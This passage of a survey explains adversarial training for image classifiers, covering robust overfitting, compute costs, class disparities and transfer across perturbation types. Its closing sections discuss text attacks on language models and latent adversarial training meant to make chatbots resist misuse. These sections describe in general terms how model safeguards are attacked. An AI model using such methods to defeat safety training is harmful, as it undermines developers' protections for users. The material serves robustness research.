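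More data can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. On RobustBench, the 2019 entry with extra unlabelled photographs beats the TRADES entry by 4.8 points on clean images, although the entries differ in other ways. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that more training data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. In the problem Tsipras and colleagues studied, no amount of data would remove the gap.

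### Robust overfitting

Researchers usually train ordinary networks for as long as their computing budget allows, because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving or level off. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction in the step size η and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They named this robust overfitting. The table gives their results under PGD.

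| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The decline is gradual and happens even when training uses multi-step PGD, unlike the sudden collapse to nearly 0% in one-step training.

Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between methods. When Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary PGD training at its best point, the error under attack was 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which had also been stopped early. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error was 50.6%. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods therefore came from the choice of when to stop. Both early-stopping figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the stopping point using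 the test images, when a fair procedure would use separate ones.

Rice and colleagues also tried larger penalties on the weights, masking parts of images, blending pairs of images and adding unlabelled data. Only the unlabelled data did better than stopping early, although robustness then varied widely from one pass through the data to the next. Yang and colleagues later found that dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3%, but gave no such gain with PGD training.

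The modern recipe addresses robust overfitting by averaging the weights and choosing the final network by its performance on held-out images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and describes these remedies as only partly successful.

A network can fit its training set perfectly and still be robust on new images. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that some large networks do both when the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough. As with the nearest-member classifier, they show that such networks exist but not that gradient descent will find them.

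### Computation

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with K steps takes K + 1 of each per update. That is 8 of each for seven-step PGD and 41 for the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST.

This count slightly overstates the arithmetic, because an attack step does not need the gradients for the parameters. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of compute, passing gradients back through the layers takes another, and computing the parameter gradients takes a third. An ordinary update then takes 3 units and an attack step takes 2. TRADES with ten steps takes 20 units for the attack and 6 for the update, which uses both the clean and the altered image. The total of 26 units is about 8.7 times that of an ordinary update,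 close to the factor of nine that Bartoldson and colleagues reported.

One-step training needs only two passes per update, but the resulting model is usually less robust, by nearly 5 points in Wong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Free adversarial training avoids the extra pass.

The losses can be much larger on unfamiliar data. *SORA* tested one-step methods with a budget of 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. AAER is the penalty on abnormal training examples described earlier.

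| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM and AAER both avoid the collapse on standard benchmarks, but on PathMNIST they gave almost no protection. The SORA paper reports a search for better settings for the older methods, which found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets. Each trial in such a search is another training run, so a fast method that needs many trials on each new dataset could end up slower than PGD.

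SORA adjusts the size of the attack step during training. It compares the input gradients before and after the step, and takes shorter steps on later batches if the two differ. The second gradient adds almost no computation, because the parameter update already produces nearly all of it. On PathMNIST, replacing this adjustment with a fixed rule reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. SORA's designers ran these tests themselves, with the same SORA settings on every dataset.

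### Unequal protection across classes

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and colleagues with finding in 2021 that robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 percentage points across classes. A model that averages 50% might correctly classify 65% of attacked images in one class and 35% in another. Later work found that the same kinds of class tend to be vulnerable. We can't tell from the range alone how much of the difference comes from adversarial training, because some classes are harder to recognise even without an attack.

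Researchers have tried to make robustness more even across classes by giving vulnerable classes more weight in the loss, adjusting the strength of the attack for each class, and training directly for the worst class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) notes that one of these groups reported a trade-off between evenness and overall robustness. *FERD* (2025) calls large differences between classes inevitable as overall robustness improves, but these results don't support such a strong claim. If an attacker can choose the class, the robustness of the weakest class matters more than the average.

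## Does the protection extend beyond the perturbations and images used in training?

An adversarially trained network usually resists perturbations smaller than the ones it trained on. It also has some protection against larger perturbations and other kinds of change, but this is often so weak that an attacker who can choose the kind of change will fool it on most images.

### Larger and smaller budgets

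Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of four ℓ∞ budgets, then tested these networks and an ordinary one at all four budgets. They used a 20-step PGD attack, so the accuracies under attack are upper bounds.

| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
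|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

When the attack budget doubles from 4/255 to 8/255, the accuracy of a network trained at 4/255 drops from 65.5% to 36.6%. Most of that drop is due to the stronger attack, since even a network trained at 8/255 reaches only 43.1% against it. Training at the smaller budget accounts for the other 6.5 points.

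Overestimating the attacker reduces robustness less than underestimating it. Against perturbations of 2/255, the network trained at 8/255 is only 3.5 points behind the best one, and against 4/255 it is slightly ahead. Its main disadvantage is on unaltered images, where it is 11 points worse than the ordinary network.

Hou and Liu try to avoid this choice with a network that takes the budget as a second input and uses it to rescale its internal features. On CIFAR-10, it beat the best network in the table at every attack budget and kept 93.9% clean accuracy. The results were worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where a wide version scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only at that budget. The defender also has to set the budget input, although the attacker chooses the actual budget. Hou and Liu report that the method still works when this setting is wrong, but the 93.9% clean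 accuracy requires the input to be set for no attack.

### Other norms and spatial changes

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested networks against two further kinds of change. The first had a limited ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Their ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 was about 7.8, while an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a total change of 48. But an ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the change, for example by taking seven colour values all the way from 0 to 1. The second was spatial, rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to 3 pixels.

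The last two columns of the table count an image as correct only if neither kind of attack fools the network.

| Training | ℓ∞ attack | Worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Worse of ℓ∞ and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 53.1% | not tested |
| Spatial only | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Both kinds named in the column | – | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on ℓ∞ perturbations gave little protection against the other two kinds. For joint training, Tramèr and Boneh attacked each image in both ways and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. This raised accuracy by 45 points in one case and 57 in the other. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, accuracy could have reached 66.2% and 71.0%, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about 5 points each time.

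They also prove that the conflict can be much worse, using the problem by Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time and 10,000 weak ones lean towards it by an average of 0.03. Consider two attacks:

1. The label is +1, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 shifts every weak feature down by 0.06. The strong feature is still +1 in 95% of cases, but the weak features now average −0.03.
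2. The label is −1, and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 reverses the sign of the strong feature. The strong feature is now +1 in 95% of cases, and the weak features average −0.03.

The two groups of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so a classifier that gets more of one group right must get more of the other wrong. The same holds with the labels swapped. Its average accuracy over the two attacks therefore cannot exceed 50%, which it could get by always giving the same answer. The conflict is far milder on CIFAR-10, so photographs must contain features that resist both kinds of attack.

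An attacker can also combine two kinds of change, using a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norms is no better than using the stronger attack alone. If the full attacks lower the score by a and b, the mixture lowers it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. This argument doesn't cover rotations, because they move pixel values around instead of adding to them. In the experiments, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered the jointly trained network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, but mixing ℓ∞ and spatial changes lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%.

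On MNIST, joint training failed for another reason, gradient masking. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on these digits apply brightness thresholds to pixels. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a single pixel past a threshold, but PGD misses this attack because the gradient is zero until the pixel reaches the threshold. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on all three norms at once, it used the same thresholds to block the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks in training. Its accuracy was only about 50% against attacks that need no gradients. Researchers had mostly associated gradient masking with one-step training, but this result shows that training with multi-step PGD can produce it too.

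### Fog, snow and other unfamiliar distortions

A defender cannot train on an attack that nobody has thought of yet. To simulate this, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* used six attacks only for testing. The snow attack optimises the brightness and direction of artificial snowflakes. The others use fog, stripy noise, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, and ℓ1 perturbations.

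Accuracy alone would be hard to compare, because some attacks are stronger than others. The paper therefore gives each network a score for each attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 means the network does as well as if it had trained on the attack. The table gives results for ImageNet-100.

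| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score on the six held-back attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best of six budgets | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training at 4/255 tripled the average score on attacks not used in training. Raising the budget to 32/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by another 16 points but lowered the score on the unseen attacks by 10.5 points. Lower clean accuracy does not fully explain this loss, because an ℓ2-trained network with only 68.3% clean accuracy still scored 50.5. Strong ℓ∞ training seems to fit the network to that one kind of perturbation. The ℓ2 networks may have had a small advantage, since one of the six attacks uses the closely related ℓ1 norm, but even the best of them scored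 only about half as high as networks trained on each attack.

Those scores are averages, but an attacker can choose the attack that works best. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of these 180 attacks, though this is a severe standard because it includes every attack at full strength.

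How far robustness carries over also depends on the starting network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) took 40 pretrained networks, trained them further on small datasets against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, and tested them on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and on ordinary corruptions such as blur. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, and TRADES generally did better than plain adversarial training. Starting from an already robust network helped most when computation was limited, but helped larger networks less. The networks had 5 million to 90 million parameters, so the ranking may differ for bigger ones.

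### Training on many attacks

Joint training takes a lot of computation if every update uses every attack. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a CIFAR-10 network already trained against ℓ∞ attacks and trained it for ten more passes through the data with 21 attacks. These were the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and 18 visible distortions such as fog, blur and colour changes. Their method uses one attack per update and favours attacks for which training on them has recently lowered the losses across the whole set of attacks.

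| Further training | Clean accuracy | Average over three norms | Average over 18 distortions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 31.1% | 35.9% | – |
| One attack per update, chosen at random | 84.6% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 2,387 s |
| One attack per update, chosen by the new method | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 2,408 s |
| All 21 attacks at every update | 84.6% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 47,241 s |

The times are averages over three datasets. Using one attack per update took about a twentieth of the time and performed almost as well. The variety of attacks matters much more than how they are chosen, since choosing at random came within half a point of the new method on the overall average. Results vary by about that much between runs.

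The gains apply to attacks that the network had trained on. Wang, Wei and colleagues set the strength of most distortions so that the starting network would score between 20% and 60%, which left plenty of room for improvement. An attacker who could choose the most effective of the 21 attacks for each image would succeed more often than the attacks do on average.

In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained copies of the same starting network, each on a different attack, and measured how this changed robustness to the other attacks. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most distortions, but training on most distortions reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to update a deployed model whenever a new attack appears.

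Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, address that problem with a penalty on how far an attack moves the network's class scores. They prove that, for a suitable loss, the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most

M · (average largest movement under attack 1 + average largest movement under attack 2) + a sampling error

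where M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. If neither attack can move the scores much, both losses must be close to the loss on clean images, and so to each other. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES, but it uses the straight-line distance between scores.

On a sequence of ℓ2, warping and recolouring attacks, the penalty improved accuracy against the worst of the three by 5.48%. The theorem does not guarantee this for a new attack, because training can reduce only the movement caused by known attacks. Dai and colleagues found that penalising the movement caused by random noise, which takes less computation, also improved protection against unfamiliar attacks during the initial training. During later updates, they had to penalise the movement caused by adversarial perturbations to keep the earlier protection.

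### Gradients that people can recognise

Adversarial training also changes what a network responds to, and some of the difference is visible when we display the network's input gradient as a picture. An ordinary network's gradient looks mostly like noise, while an adversarially trained network's gradient tends to follow the object's outlines and markings. This makes sense if training has taught the network to ignore faint patterns, because raising its score for "cat" then requires changing more substantial features.

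In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) describes a demonstration by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues. They used PGD to alter a photograph of a dog so as to lower a robust classifier's loss for the class "cat", and the picture began to look like a cat. With an ordinary network, the same procedure produces a grainy picture of a dog that the network classifies as a cat. Santurkar and colleagues also used a single robust classifier to fill in missing parts of images and turn sketches into pictures, although nobody had trained it to generate images.

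Sandoval-Segura extended this to segmentation networks, which label every pixel, and used them to fill in missing regions of images. Under a three-step PGD attack, adversarial training raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 20.5% to 80.4%, but the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged equally across classes, was only 15.5%. Adversarial training also lowered this overlap on clean images from 60.5% to 32.2%, perhaps partly because he lacked the resources to finish the training.

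Recognisable gradients do not prove that a classifier is robust. Sandoval-Segura cites an experiment by Gunjan Aggarwal and colleagues in which training against a weak attack produced recognisable gradients but little or no robustness. He also cites work that produced such gradients with randomised smoothing, so adversarial training is not the only way to get them.

There is better evidence that robust networks share some sensitivities with biological vision. Reznik and colleagues cite studies in which altering images to change a robust network's output also influenced people's judgements and the responses of neurons in monkeys. In an earlier study on MNIST and CIFAR-10, researchers made images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one.

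### Where robust networks and people disagree

Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks also draw the boundaries between categories where people do. They made images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed:

1. Choose two of four robust classifiers, f₁ and f₂, and two of eight classes, A and B, such as "lion" and "race car".
2. Use BigGAN, a network that generates images, to produce a picture from a list of random numbers and a mixture of the two classes.
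3. Score the picture by −log f₁(A) − log f₂(B), which is low only if the first classifier is confident of A and the second of B.
4. Adjust the random numbers and the mixture to lower the score, using an evolutionary search that needs no gradients.

They kept three images for each combination of classifiers and classes, or 1,008 in all. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 168 images each, with no time limit, so ten people judged each image.

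On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, a classifier's answer matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, depending on the classifier. The majority answer of the other nine people matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. When the comparison was limited to images on which all ten people agreed, the classifiers still matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

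The experiment's design explains part of this result. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them, and the four classifiers must average about 50% however good they are. But one could still have scored much higher. If it had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged about 38%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated human choices from each classifier's own predictions, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them. The informative result is that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

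Classifiers that the images did not target give a fairer estimate of the general gap between classifiers and people. Each of the four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made with the other three. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the images, and these agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under PGD predicted which of the 17 came closest to people, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

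Even this comparison is somewhat biased against the classifiers. The search chose images on which robust networks disagree, without a similar search for images that people find ambiguous, and other robust networks with similar training probably also do worse on the chosen images. On ordinary photographs, robust classifiers would agree with people much more often than 67.3% of the time.

The study also included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it cannot show whether adversarial training moved the boundaries towards people's or away from them. The disagreements do not contradict the classifiers' robustness, because the classifiers were trained to keep their answers only within 4/255 of real photographs, and these images lie outside those regions. The experiment does show that even one of the most robust classifiers available can confidently put an image in a category that nearly everyone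 rejects.

### Text has no small norm ball

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but can't change a token by a similarly small amount, so PGD cannot take small steps through text. A norm ball around a sentence also has no obvious meaning.

The number of changed words, a count similar to the ℓ0 norm's count of changed pixels, is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, while a careful paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the meaning. Researchers therefore require the altered text to mean the same as the original, and a human must again judge whether it does.

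*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) sorts attacks by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. In one of its examples, a classifier labels a film review "negative" with 78.0% confidence. Replacing five words with near-synonyms, such as "terrible" with "horrific", changes the label to "positive" with 59.8% confidence, although a person would still read the review as negative.

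Other attacks are less careful. An early one replaced words at random, so the result often made little sense. Later ones chose substitutes with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent tokens, and used a language model to discard words that did not fit. Critics pointed out that these substitutes do not always have the same meaning as the original words. An attack that changes the meaning of a text can make a model look fragile when it was right to change its answer.

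Training on altered text is slow because there are so many possible changes. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Even with at most three substitutions, there are about 147,000 versions, and gradients can't be used to move directly from one to the next.

Perturbing embeddings avoids this problem because they are lists of numbers, and a network can process points between them. Training can then use the same min-max objective as for images, with PGD perturbing the embeddings instead of the pixels. The correct label is replaced by the output the model should give, which for a chatbot might be a refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues took this approach with language models in 2024. Latent adversarial training instead adds δ to the hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Perturbing a late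 layer reduces the computation in each attack step, because the gradient has to pass back only through the layers after it.

Both methods train against perturbed embeddings, which no user can type. If the nearest other token is further away than ε, the ball of radius ε around a word's embedding contains no other word, so the model could resist every perturbation in that ball and still fail when someone replaces a single word. Most points in the ball also correspond to no text, so some of the training may go towards resisting inputs that can never occur.

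Image researchers can measure robustness to the perturbations used in training and treat any wider protection as an extra benefit. A language model trained on perturbed embeddings or hidden states, however, has no protection against real attacks unless its robustness generalises to changes in the text. The results on images suggest caution, because protection carried over well between some kinds of change and hardly at all between others. Evaluators therefore need to attack the text itself, in several ways that training did not imitate. They also need to check that the model still answers ordinary requests, since a chatbot that refused everything would resist any attempt to make it misbehave.

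An attacker can change the picture, the text, or both when a vision-language model takes them as input. Changes to the picture can be limited to a norm ball, so developers can use PGD to train the part of the model that processes images. That training does not cover changes to the text or to both inputs at once. Tramèr and Boneh's mixture of small rotations and pixel changes suggests that a combined attack can be stronger than either attack alone.
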